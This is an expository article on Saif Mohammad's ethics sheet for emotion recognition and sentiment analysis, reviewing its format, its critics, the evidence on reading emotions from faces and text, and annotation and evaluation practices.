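# Saif M. Mohammad's Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis

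## What is the ethics sheet, and why was it written?

Automatic emotion recognition (AER) software infers something about people's emotions from what they write or say, or from their faces, movements and bodily signals. Sentiment analysis, a close relative, infers whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, usually towards a product, person or idea. Companies use these tools to follow customers' opinions of their products, and health researchers use them to study loneliness and depression. Mohammad's *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2022) collects fifty ethical considerations for anyone who builds or uses such software. What he calls an ethics sheet resembles a survey article, but it covers a field's ethical problems instead of its methods.

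Saif M. Mohammad is a principal research scientist at the National Research Council Canada who studies how people express emotion in language. He also makes the kind of tools the ethics sheet discusses. One listed on his website is the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a widely used set of words and the emotions people associate with them.

"Emotion recognition" covers several different jobs, and Mohammad separates them with a tweet by someone called Sara, which someone called Li reads. A system might try to infer what Sara feels, or what she is trying to convey, or what Li thinks she feels, or what Li feels on reading her. Suppose the tweet is "Great, the train is late again." Sara may be mostly tired and want to sound wry, while Li takes her to be furious and is rather amused. A program that only counts cheerful words would miss all of this and return "happy", because the tweet contains "great". Mohammad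 notes that many systems do measure only how emotional the wording is, even where their makers state a more ambitious goal. Buyers add to the muddle when they have one of these jobs in mind and assume that an off-the-shelf product does it. (Sentiment analysis, in this scheme, is the job of working out whether Sara likes her new phone.)

By 2021 the confusion had consequences outside research. Critics accused companies and governments of using AER to invade privacy, exploiting vulnerable groups and selling pseudo-science. One report Mohammad cites, by the journalist Jane Wakefield, describes the testing of emotion-detection software on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. He says he wrote the sheet to organize his own thoughts about responsible research, and hoped others would find it useful.

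### Why a whole task needs a sheet

Mohammad (2022) argues for the format in a companion paper, *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, which he presented at the 2022 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP). He distinguishes a task, which is anything people may want to automate with AI, from a system, which is one model for that task. His example of a task is detecting personality traits from what people say. Before anyone builds a detector, they need to settle what automating this would do to society, how someone could misuse it, whether there is enough science to justify an attempt, and which theory of personality to use. The answers will be much the same for every detector, so it makes little sense for each team to work them out alone.

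Datasheets and model cards were already in use. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its composition and intended uses, and a model card does the same for a trained model and reports its performance in various contexts. Mohammad thinks well of both but sees limits. The people who write them want others to accept their work, so they have a reason to describe it favorably. They can also fall back on boilerplate. Most importantly, they write these documents after the dataset or model exists, when it is too late to decide against building it. Mohammad wants people to read an ethics sheet before they start. He has newcomers especially in mind because tens of thousands of people enter AI research every year, many under pressure to publish within months, and few have time to assemble the ethics literature themselves.

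An ethics sheet begins with a preface in which the authors explain how they came to write it and what experience they bring. It then defines the task, sets the scope, summarizes the benefits, and presents the ethical considerations, which Mohammad calls "the star of the show". The considerations should come with trade-offs, ways to reduce harm, and citations. He would like separate versions for different readers, including one for the general public on how the systems affect them and how they can push back. The emotion sheet is the version for researchers and developers.

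The companion paper also offers a template of fifty entries for other tasks. These are the emotion sheet's headings with most references to emotion removed, so "Embracing Neurodiversity" becomes "Embracing Diversity" and "Emotion Management, Manipulation" becomes "Communication Management, Manipulation". Authors may skip entries that do not apply. Because the template generalises from a single worked case, some entries suit other tasks less well. The right against self-incrimination (#45) is an obvious concern for lie detection, but it is harder to see how it would apply to text summarisation.

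### How Mohammad made this one

Mohammad posted drafts of both papers as blog posts on 5 July 2021, the emotion sheet with an open invitation to comment. He also discussed it with scholars in computer science, psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and the social sciences, and incorporated their comments before the journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted the article that December. He is its only author and writes, "I do not speak for the AER community." The consultation he describes was largely among scholars, which is in slight tension with consideration #8, where he urges builders to involve the people a technology affects in its design. He answers in the companion paper that a sheet can start small and include more people's views later.

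The sheet mainly covers written text. Mohammad expects several of its points to apply also to faces, voices and other signals, and he takes some of his examples from these. The fifty considerations fall into five groups, and an appendix condenses them into 57 recommendations.

| Group | Considerations | Recommendations | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | 10 (#1–#10) | 13 | Which emotion task is this, and who benefits from automating it? |
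| Data | 13 (#11–#23) | 20 | Who labelled the texts, and whose voices are missing? |
| Method | 8 (#24–#31) | 4 | What does extra accuracy cost in privacy or energy? |
| Impact and evaluation | 10 (#32–#41) | 6 | For whom does the system fail, and can they contest the result? |
| Privacy and social groups | 9 (#42–#50) | 14 | Did people consent, and could a state use this for surveillance? |

The first four groups follow the order in which a team builds a system, while the fifth applies to every stage. Data gets the most attention by either count.

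The preface begins with the question of whether anyone should build these systems at all. Mohammad says the sheet "will not explicitly answer the question", though it should help readers think it through. He declines to answer partly because the question is too vague. Many people would object to an insurer that sets premiums by inferred emotions, but far fewer would object to a linguist who studies how people express gratitude. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, also decline to tell readers what is right or wrong, and offer them tools for making and defending their own choices.

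However, Mohammad is less neutral than this suggests. A few lines later he argues that machines need at least a limited ability to recognise emotion if they are to deal with people usefully and respectfully, and that they will then inevitably do some harm. He is therefore arguing for building them, but carefully. He also calls certain uses simply inappropriate. The fifty points include much of the evidence used by people who want the whole enterprise to stop, but Mohammad does not argue for stopping it.

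### Objections to the format

Researchers who already work on a task are the obvious people to write its ethics sheet, but they may also have the most blind spots, as Mohammad concedes in the questions and answers at the end of the companion paper. He proposes bringing in newcomers, especially from psychology, linguistics and the social sciences, and eventually everyone with a stake in the technology. This addresses blind spots better than conflicts of interest. Mohammad faults datasheets because the people who write them have a stake in the work they describe, yet he also says that academics are often free of such conflicts because they do not risk their jobs by raising concerns. Both points have some merit. Someone writing an ethics sheet is not trying to get a particular system past reviewers, but a researcher who has spent a career on emotion in text surely has some stake in whether the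 field should exist.

Another problem is that people usually learn about harms after a system is in use, so a sheet written beforehand may miss the ones that matter. Mohammad accepts that every sheet will be incomplete. He replies that AI researchers have not tried very hard to anticipate harm, and that a written document at least gives others something to challenge and revise. This is a good reply as long as somebody revises the sheet. The published sheet is version 1.0, and the publication list on Mohammad's website, which includes papers for a conference in July 2026, shows no version 2. The technology has changed a lot since he wrote the sheet, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. The sheet's example of a large language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

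Mohammad gives two answers to the question of whether ethics sheets would slow research down. The first is that a sheet helps people who want to work responsibly do so sooner, and the second is that slowing down is good where speed comes at other people's expense. The first is plausible, because one author's reading can save hundreds of others from having to do it themselves. But it only covers people who already want to work responsibly, since a team that does not care can ignore the sheet and lose no time.

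The worry Mohammad takes most seriously is that people will treat a single sheet as the authority on its task. He wants different teams to write several sheets for each task, and warns against single authoritative sheets with "no dissenting voices". He thinks large community efforts would not solve this, because committees tend to keep only the uncontroversial points that leave existing power structures alone. His approach depends on other teams writing sheets, and until they do, the only sheet on emotion recognition is the authority by default.

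Consideration #41 is ethics washing, which means giving ethics superficial attention for appearances. Mohammad gives it one short paragraph, mostly tips from a news article such as "Share your shortcomings". The sheet itself could be used for ethics washing, since a company could cite it, work through the appendix and announce that its product is responsible. Mohammad warns that following the recommendations "does not guarantee 'ethicalness'", but none of the 57 recommendations deals with ethics washing, and the format has no outside check on whether anyone's engagement is sincere. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research with large language models, makes the general point that adopting a ready-made toolkit does not solve the problem, because the toolkit only works for people who reflect while they use it.

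### Can fifty unranked points guide a decision?

The numbers #1 to #50 do not rank the items by importance. For example, a model's carbon footprint (#31) comes before mass surveillance (#44). The entry on harms caused by systems that work as intended (#39) is three sentences long.

Some of the points also conflict. Suppose a team finds that its system misreads short messages. More context about each writer would help (#27), but gathering it intrudes on their privacy (#42). To learn whether the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group, the team also needs separate results for each group (#47). That requires asking people about their ethnicity (#50), and publishing the comparison may encourage readers to believe in innate differences between groups (#49). Mohammad describes all of these tensions. On the first, he tells the team to work out the right balance for its context, which is correct but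 gives little help in finding that balance.

The sheet's lack of a ranking can be defended, because the right order of importance changes with the setting and a fixed ranking would often be wrong. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives the example of a surveillance camera, which calls for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. The framework also includes a checklist, but only to get people past the problem of "where to begin". Trainees then debate in groups which issues are most urgent, partly to guard against a "tick-box" habit of mind. Mohammad's sheet provides a list but no similar procedure for deciding which issues matter most.

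The ethics sheet does have a rough, implicit hierarchy. Most of its recommendations are for builders to consider, examine or report something, but a few are flat prohibitions, such as the rule against using AER for fully automated decisions. The questions about task design also serve as an initial screen, since a team that cannot say who benefits has little reason to go on to the data. The sheet can therefore rule out some projects and stop a team from overlooking a problem, but the team will have to set its own priorities in close cases, where every option disadvantages someone.

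### Uptake

There is little evidence that the format has spread. Mohammad gave several talks on it in 2021 and 2022, including one at the Alan Turing Institute in London, but his publication list contains no second sheet. Nobody else seems to have published one for another task, though the literature is so large that one could easily exist.

Ungless and colleagues give the clearest endorsement, recommending ethics sheets as a way to think about ethics from the beginning of a project, including whether to take on the task at all. They describe the sheets as sets of questions to ask and answer before starting. This is much less than Mohammad proposed, perhaps because busy readers use only part of a forty-page article, which he calls "a somewhat longish document" in his slides.

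A shorter document, a checklist on ethics and reproducibility, did better. In 2022 the organisers of NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, helped add it to the template authors use to submit papers, as NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains. Authors therefore see it even if they aren't looking for ethical advice.

The checklist is also used in teaching. Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, describe a university course on ethics in NLP in which students test published papers against it. In another exercise, students label texts with emotions, then discuss whether they can agree on the labels and whether the task is feasible. Both questions are typical of the ethics sheet, and students interviewed Mohammad, among other experts, in the course's first year. But Nissim and colleagues do not cite the ethics sheet when they list good practices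 that have emerged in the field, naming data statements and model cards instead.

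## Can software tell what a person feels?

In the preface to the ethics sheet, Mohammad answers "No" to the question of whether machines can ever infer someone's true emotional state. He says they can infer some small aspect of a person's emotions, or of the emotions the person is trying to convey, well enough to be useful in some contexts. He compares this to machine translation. A translation program does not understand the text or know what the user wants it for, yet it often produces something usable and occasionally something harmful. He expects much the same of emotion software, except that emotions are more private and more complex.

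### Why the first answer is no

Mohammad points out that people express the same feeling differently, and that the same words can come from different feelings, depending on the speaker's culture, relationships and recent experiences (#3). A program usually has little besides the words to go on. It also learns from labels that rarely record feelings. In most emotion datasets, the annotators did not write the texts, so their labels record the emotion they perceived. When writers supply the labels themselves, as with a hashtag like #angry, the labels record what the writers chose to convey. Even a model that predicted such labels perfectly would predict only what annotators perceive or what writers convey.

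The point about labels is the strongest part of the argument because it holds however good the model is. But it depends on how researchers collect data, and some have since asked people directly what they feel. The weakest part is Mohammad's assertion that nobody could capture a person's full emotional experience even with access to every electrical signal in the brain. He does not argue for this, and the word "full" makes it easy to defend but not very informative. A doctor cannot capture a patient's full experience of pain either, but can still learn enough to treat it. Most uses only require software to get one aspect right often enough, such as whether a feeling is pleasant, and only experiments can show whether it does.

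Mohammad recommends that systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional state" from words, faces or gait (#1). He wants builders to state a more modest goal, as the organisers of SemEval-2025 Task 11, an emotion recognition competition, did when they chose perceived emotion. For customer reviews, it may be enough to measure how emotional the wording is, since angry words probably reflect the customer's opinion of the product. This method is less reliable for film reviews, where "terrifying" might describe the plot.

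This recommendation restricts what builders say about a product, and a company could follow it without changing the software. The company would replace "detects frustrated customers" with "flags messages that most readers would find frustrated." The change matters because a buyer can see from the second description that the customer may not be frustrated.

### Four theories of emotion

Builders also have to decide what an emotion is before asking anyone to label one (#2). Mohammad reviews four theories of emotion, which would treat a waiter's message, "They cancelled my shift again", quite differently.

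Basic emotions theory, which Paul Ekman made popular from the 1960s, holds that a few emotions, such as joy, fear and sadness, are universal and that each has its own facial expression. A builder who accepts it needs a short list of labels and would probably file the message under anger. Dimensional theory rates feelings on scales, mainly valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how active or sluggish it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). A builder who accepts this theory would predict numbers, perhaps low valence and low dominance, without choosing between anger and sadness.

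According to appraisal theory, emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event. The waiter may have needed the money or wanted the evening off, so the builder needs to know about his circumstances. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of this idea in which observers first infer how someone has appraised a situation and then name an emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in her theory of constructed emotion that the brain builds emotions from bodily signals and experience of the world. If she is right, anger has no fixed signature for software to find, and the waiter's anger may have little in common with his manager's.

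Machine learning researchers have gravitated to the first theory, largely because it is easy to label data with a short list of emotions. Mohammad considers many of its tenets "debunked", including the fixed link between emotions and facial expressions. He still accepts categories such as joy and guilt for work on text, since people talk about their feelings in these terms. But he warns against calling them "basic emotions", because using the phrase endorses the whole theory. He worries that careless endorsements encourage physiognomy, the old belief that outward appearance reveals a person's inner state.

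Mohammad suggests using the dimensional or the constructed theory to predict health or behaviour. The dimensional theory gives builders something definite to predict. The constructed theory is much harder to use, since it mostly rules out assumptions, and he does not explain what a system based on it would output.

### What faces reveal

Mohammad's case against face-reading software relies on a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined what they call the common view, that people smile when happy and scowl when angry reliably enough for others to infer the emotion from the face. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people do not reliably make the expected face when they feel the emotion. The faces are also not specific to one emotion, since a scowl can accompany several emotions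 or none. They also found that researchers have not sufficiently documented how culture and context affect the link between faces and emotions.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 25 of those and in 45 (5%) of the other 900. A program that treats every scowl as anger would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments, and 45 of its 70 alarms would be false.

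Actors do not follow the stereotypes very closely either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers' judgements of the photographs also changed once they knew the scenario.

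Defenders of emotional expressions reply that modern basic emotions theory proposes a typical face for each emotion, from which people depart because of manners, culture or efforts to hide what they feel. Barrett and colleagues themselves report that two of the theory's proponents, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. Allowing for this variation makes the theory more plausible, but it does not help developers much, because their software would have to detect when someone is being polite.

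In a separate exchange with Barrett, Keltner and a co-author point to nearly 200 replications of studies in which people from very different cultures match faces to emotion words. They reply to the objection that a list of words steers the answers by citing evidence that people in rural India and the United States also gave similar answers in their own words. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) criticizes the classic studies for using stagey, static faces. Even if the recognition studies are sound, they test which emotions people perceive in faces. People everywhere might agree that a scowl means anger even if they usually don't scowl when angry.

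A third reply is to abandon the short list of basic emotions. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, argue that reported experience has many dimensions, with gradients between fear and neighbouring categories, for example. *Mapping the Passions* also proposes an alternative to the "basic six", and a later paper listed by Hume AI, a company that sells audio models, describes blends of more than 20 emotions. Other researchers who think emotions evolved accept that many have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples. These positions may keep the scientific study of expression viable, but they count against any product that sorts faces into six categories.

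Mohammad goes further than the review when he writes that there is "little credible evidence" connecting facial expressions with internal states. Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected faces more often than chance. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (2017) reports that observers' ratings of people's faces during amusing or sad films were associated with what those people said they felt. Faces therefore carry some information. Mohammad says some techniques are so unreliable that they are "essentially pseudoscience" (#32). That label suits a company's claim to know a person's emotion from one expression, but it seems too harsh for a researcher's finding of a weak correlation.

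### Is language better evidence?

Mohammad thinks language is a better guide to what a person feels than facial expressions are. He contrasts the weak evidence for faces with "a substantial amount of work" on language as a window into the mind, although he adds that nobody has shown that language reveals even a substantial part of someone's emotional state. One reason to agree with him is that people can write that they are furious and explain why, but they can't explain why with a facial expression.

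Mohammad does not hold faces and language to the same standard of evidence. For faces, he cites a review of how often particular emotions and facial expressions occur together. For language, he mostly cites broad works by linguists and psychologists, such as Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker, which do not establish how often an angry person writes angry words. Writers can also choose their words more carefully than most people control their faces. A fair comparison would test text and faces against the same people's reports of how they felt.

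El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, ran a comparison of this kind for text and voice, but not for faces. They trained models on podcast clips rated by outside listeners, then tested them on people who had spoken about themselves and rated their own feelings right afterwards. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement, the text models scored about 0.31 for valence and the voice model 0.26. For arousal, all the models scored close to zero. In a second dataset, of acted conversations, the voice model did slightly better than the text models on valence and clearly better on arousal. Any advantage language has over voice seems to be small and to depend on the setting.

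### Can readers recover what a writer expressed?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for text in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They asked 123 American social media users to upload a total of 729 of their own posts and tick every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts, and the researchers took a majority vote within each group.

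They scored the results with two measures. Suppose an author marks 10 of 100 posts as angry and a reader also marks 10, but only 5 of them are the same posts. The reader's precision, the share of her labels that match the author's, is 0.5. Her recall, the share of the author's angry posts that she found, is also 0.5. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which again gives 0.5. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, so grief counts as much as joy even though it is rarer.

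Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The author and reader agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but since each labels only 10 posts as angry, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Who labelled the posts | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, 7 broad groups |
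|---|---|---|
| People demographically like the author | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People unlike the author | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions, so even at their best the annotators did only about as well as the reader in the example. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the low scores, since they stayed modest after Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven. Annotators did well when authors used words such as "happy" or "thank you" and badly when a post had no such words. For example, one author used a smiley when introducing a pet dove and ticked love, excitement and optimism.

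The models scored higher than the human annotators, mainly because they selected more emotions. Their precision was 0.38, the same as for annotators who resembled the author, but their recall was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for those annotators. The models labelled only 0.1% of posts as neutral, while the authors labelled 6.3% that way. A company that used these models would miss fewer emotions than a human reader, but each emotion it reported would be just as likely to be one the author had not expressed.

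Li and colleagues present their results as evidence about posters' private states, which is slightly misleading. The posters ticked the emotions *expressed in the post*, and someone who posts a cheerful holiday photo after a quarrel can correctly tick joy. The study therefore tests whether others can identify the emotion a post conveys, and felt emotion is probably harder to identify. The study also tests more than language, because 56% of the posts included images. A score of 1.0 is not a realistic ceiling, since a poster who repeated the task a month later might well tick different boxes. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

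### Have newer models closed the gap?

Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, tested GPT-5 on self-reported ratings, which are closer to felt emotion. American service workers answered "How are you feeling?" in short essays or lists of words, and rated their own valence and arousal. The system's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Its valence predictions were off by about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

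This is a good result, but the task was easy because the writers were trying to say how they felt. A simple baseline built on BERT, a language model from 2018, already reached 0.557 for valence. The gain over the baseline was much larger for arousal, where the baseline reached 0.299, but it came mostly from people whose earlier answers the system already had.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, instead tested whether models reproduce the spread of human opinion about perceived emotion. They had four models label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, then compared the results with labels from several people. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.59. A much smaller model trained on the same dataset scored 0.30. The models tracked human judgements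 well for gratitude and love, which people tend to name outright, and poorly for approval and realisation, which readers must infer from context.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, cheap models, and none of these studies tests the strongest systems of late 2026. Those systems may well be better at sarcasm and context, but they would still lack any information the writer left out. The improvement should therefore be greatest on texts that contain clues the older models missed.

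### Who can check the answer?

All of this assumes that people know what they feel, but Mohammad denies that they know it fully. He still calls them "the best judges of their emotions" (#16), which is consistent because the best available judge can still be wrong. Some people have alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, and Mohammad notes that people in general are poor at remembering how they felt over the past week or month (#4).

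The timing of a self-report seems to matter too. In the recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used, outside listeners barely agreed with speakers who had rated themselves straight after speaking (0.30 for valence and roughly zero for arousal). They agreed far more with the actors, who had rated themselves after watching their recordings (0.78 and 0.56). El-Tawil and colleagues suspect that the delay explains much of the difference. If so, people who watch themselves on video may be judging their feelings partly as an outsider would, and a system could match their reports well without getting closer to what they felt at the time. Acting may also explain some of the difference, since actors try to make emotions visible.

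El-Tawil and colleagues also found that agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about things that mattered to them. This is the most encouraging result for emotion software, and it fits appraisal theory. But the language model that classified passages as significant also produced some of the highest scores, and it may partly have selected passages whose emotion was easy to read.

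Researchers cannot avoid the problem by checking the reports from outside. Li and colleagues found that 9.2% of the labels authors gave their own posts seemed spurious, but they kept those labels because nobody can verify another person's inner state. They had judged the labels by reading the posts, which is the method their study calls into question.

Self-reports and text can also lead to different conclusions about whether an intervention worked. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) is a pilot trial of a mindfulness chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy. Its users' language became more positive than that of people who used a general chatbot, but the moods the two groups reported with emojis did not differ significantly. An evaluator who looked only at the text would have found a benefit that the users did not clearly report. Emojis are a coarse measure of mood, so the chatbot may still have helped,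 but the text alone could not have established that.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, draws the stronger conclusion that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about what it means. He defines an emotion's meaning as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give. Some of their disagreement would remain however many annotators took part, and a handful of annotators is too few to estimate that part accurately for a single text. He adds the premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The conclusion is attractive, but the statistics do little to support it because they concern what *other people* perceive. A text on which every annotator agreed could still misrepresent its author. At the end, Inoshita adds a better reason to defer to the person, which is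 that she knows more about the context.

### Trends are safer than verdicts

Mohammad has more confidence in software that tracks large groups than in software that judges individuals (#5). A system usually has very little information about any one person and relies on what is typical of others, so it is wrong most often about people who are atypical. With many texts, some of the errors cancel out. Suppose each score equals the true value plus a constant bias plus random error. Averaging 10,000 independent messages reduces the typical random error to a hundredth, because that error falls with the square root of the number of messages. The bias remains in each average, but subtracting April's average from May's removes it.

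This is why changes over time are safer to rely on than absolute levels, but only while the bias stays constant. If teenagers adopt a new word of praise that the software counts as negative, the public will appear to be getting gloomier. A system that misreads one social group more than another will also show a false trend when that group starts to post more. Averaging also cannot turn conveyed emotion into felt emotion. If everyone hides their distress, the average will not show it. Mohammad therefore wants public health researchers to treat such trends as one source of evidence among several.

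Following one person over many texts lies somewhere in between. People differ in their usual mood and in how quickly they return to it, so comparing someone with her own past is fairer than comparing her with strangers (#28). Even then, the texts may not be the most useful data. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues predicted how the service workers' feelings would change next, their best model used only the workers' previous ratings and a profile of each worker learned from the data. Adding text to a simple baseline reduced its correlation for valence from 0.615 to 0.430.

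Illness complicates both kinds of inference. Mohammad writes that conditions such as Parkinson's disease, depression and heart disease affect people's emotional lives, and that existing systems cannot handle the resulting differences (#4). A patient's messages might become flatter because she feels worse, or because her illness or medication has changed how she writes. In a group, the bias may shift as more people fall ill, which is when a health agency most wants to rely on the trend. Mohammad therefore opposes using these systems where their decisions could harm people. He thinks they can help patients record their moods, because memory is unreliable, as long as clinicians interpret the record alongside other information. However, the software is often most likely to misread the emotions of the patients who would benefit most from such a record.

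## What does the sheet ask of people who build and test these systems?

People show anger in many ways. One customer writes "I am furious", another writes "Fine. Whatever.", and a third makes a joke. A system trained mostly on texts like the first will detect that customer's anger and miss the others'. Mohammad worries that users may also take the system's behaviour as a sign of which expressions are normal, and conclude that their own are not (#14). He compares AER to animated films, which can show audiences around the world either a few stock expressions or the real variety.

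Mohammad cites no evidence that emotion software changes how people express themselves, and someone whose posts a company scores in bulk will probably never learn the scores. The worry that it does is more convincing for chatbots and automated job interviews, where people notice what gets a response and may adapt.

Mohammad asks builders to draw their data from varied sources and limit how many texts come from one person, since a small share of users write most tweets. In a study of loneliness, he and his colleagues kept at most three tweets per person. Text from the internet also over-represents people who are well off, Western, white and English-speaking (#18), so he asks teams to reserve part of their funding for marginalised communities and less-studied languages.

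The competition Mohammad co-organised follows much of this advice. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes data in more than 30 languages, which fluent speakers labelled for six emotions. (The first author, Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, is a different person from Saif Mohammad.) But most of the languages had few annotators. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), which presents most of the same datasets, reports that 122 people labelled the English texts, while three people labelled all 5,514 Swahili texts. Three annotators are much better than none, but they can't represent the variety of a language with tens of millions of speakers.

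### What happens when builders merge labels

Annotators often disagree about a text, and builders usually keep whichever label most of them chose. Mohammad objects that this tends to preserve the majority group's perceptions at the expense of everyone else's (#17). The SemEval organisers used a more generous rule. Each annotator rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and the emotion counted as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the mean rating exceeded 0.5. With five annotators, the rule works like this:

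| Five ratings for anger | Mean | SemEval rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | Kept | Dropped |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | Dropped (one annotator) | Dropped |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | Kept | Kept |

The mean equals the share of annotators who marked the emotion multiplied by the average rating they gave it. If they all chose 1, more than half of the annotators must have marked it, as in a majority vote. If they all chose 3, just over a sixth is enough, as long as that is at least two people. The rule therefore counts an emotion that only a minority perceives if they perceive it strongly, but not if they perceive it faintly. It also gives extra weight to annotators who use high ratings freely. Where only three people label each text, as in Swahili, two are a majority, so the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

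Mohammad's main remedy is to release every annotator's labels along with any merged version, as the *BRIGHTER* team did. He also suggests providing separate sets of labels for relevant demographic groups and asks teams that use majority voting to acknowledge whose views it may miss.

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, give a good reason to release individual labels instead of just the percentage of annotators who chose each emotion. Suppose half the annotators mark a text as joyful and the other half as sad, or half mark it as both and the rest mark nothing. The percentages are the same, but in the first case people read the text in two ways, and in the second some of them find it bittersweet.

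Blank answers can also look like disagreement. Three annotators labelled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* for Öhman and colleagues. One gave an emotion for 1,593 passages, another for 1,369, and the third for only 184. Anyone who read the third annotator's blanks as "no emotion" would see widespread disagreement that was mostly missing data.

In earlier work that Öhman and colleagues summarise, models trained on single labels could score higher on F1, while models trained on the spread of labels better matched the spread of human opinion. A team that wants to top a leaderboard may therefore have a reason to ignore Mohammad's advice to keep the disagreement between annotators.

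### Minority reading, mistake or prejudice?

Mohammad admits that keeping every label means keeping some that come from mistakes, sabotage or bigotry, along with unusual but valid readings. Researchers can see from *BRIGHTER*'s individual labels that one annotator in five found a text threatening, but they can't see why.

Whether a disagreement between annotators counts as an error depends on the reason for it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions, and as legitimate variation if annotators chose different but valid labels. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), managers can retrain annotators who ignore instructions, but should improve the instructions or the list of labels when the answer depends on personal beliefs. It cites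 a finding that managers often treat all low agreement as error, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible. Managers who do this would see many errors in emotion data, where agreement can be low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of only 0.27 for GoEmotions, a widely used set of Reddit comments.

That paper proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree with one another and modelling each group's perspective. This is the kind of statistical method Mohammad hoped for, and it should help with carelessness, because random mistakes form no consistent pattern. It should help less with prejudice, since prejudiced annotators may agree closely with one another. Mohammad therefore also wants people to check the labels by hand, but he doesn't say who should decide which opinions are unacceptable. When the texts come from a particular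 community, its members are an obvious choice.

Mohammad also asks teams to protect annotators by first consulting an ethics board, warning them about distressing texts, limiting how many each person reads and offering psychological help where needed (#22). He adds that debates about crowdsourcing are mostly about pay, and that workers' invisibility and lack of any chance to progress get less attention (#23).

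### Choosing and testing a model

A model can learn a misleading pattern even when its labels are good. Mohammad mentions abusive-language detectors that marked any comment containing words such as "gay", "muslim" or "jew" as offensive, because of how their makers had collected the training data (#26). An ordinary test may not reveal this if the test set comes from the same source as the training set, because the same shortcut works on both.

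Mohammad recommends testing systems on many datasets, including some that differ greatly from the training data (#35). Systems perform worse when the subject matter changes or when language changes over time (#19, #29). For example, a model trained on product reviews may learn that "unpredictable" is negative, as it is for brakes, and then misclassify a review that praises a thriller as unpredictable.

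The SemEval results show that a good score in one language can hide poor scores in others. The best system for Hindi reached a macro F1 of 0.93, and the best for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, reached 0.33. Much of that gap may be unrelated to language, because the Hindi annotators had made up emotional sentences for the purpose and most of these had a single label. Mozambican Portuguese, where the best score was 0.55, is a fairer comparison because the organisers had translated the Emakhuwa texts from it. Even with the same content, the systems did far worse in the language with fewer resources. The systems date from early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

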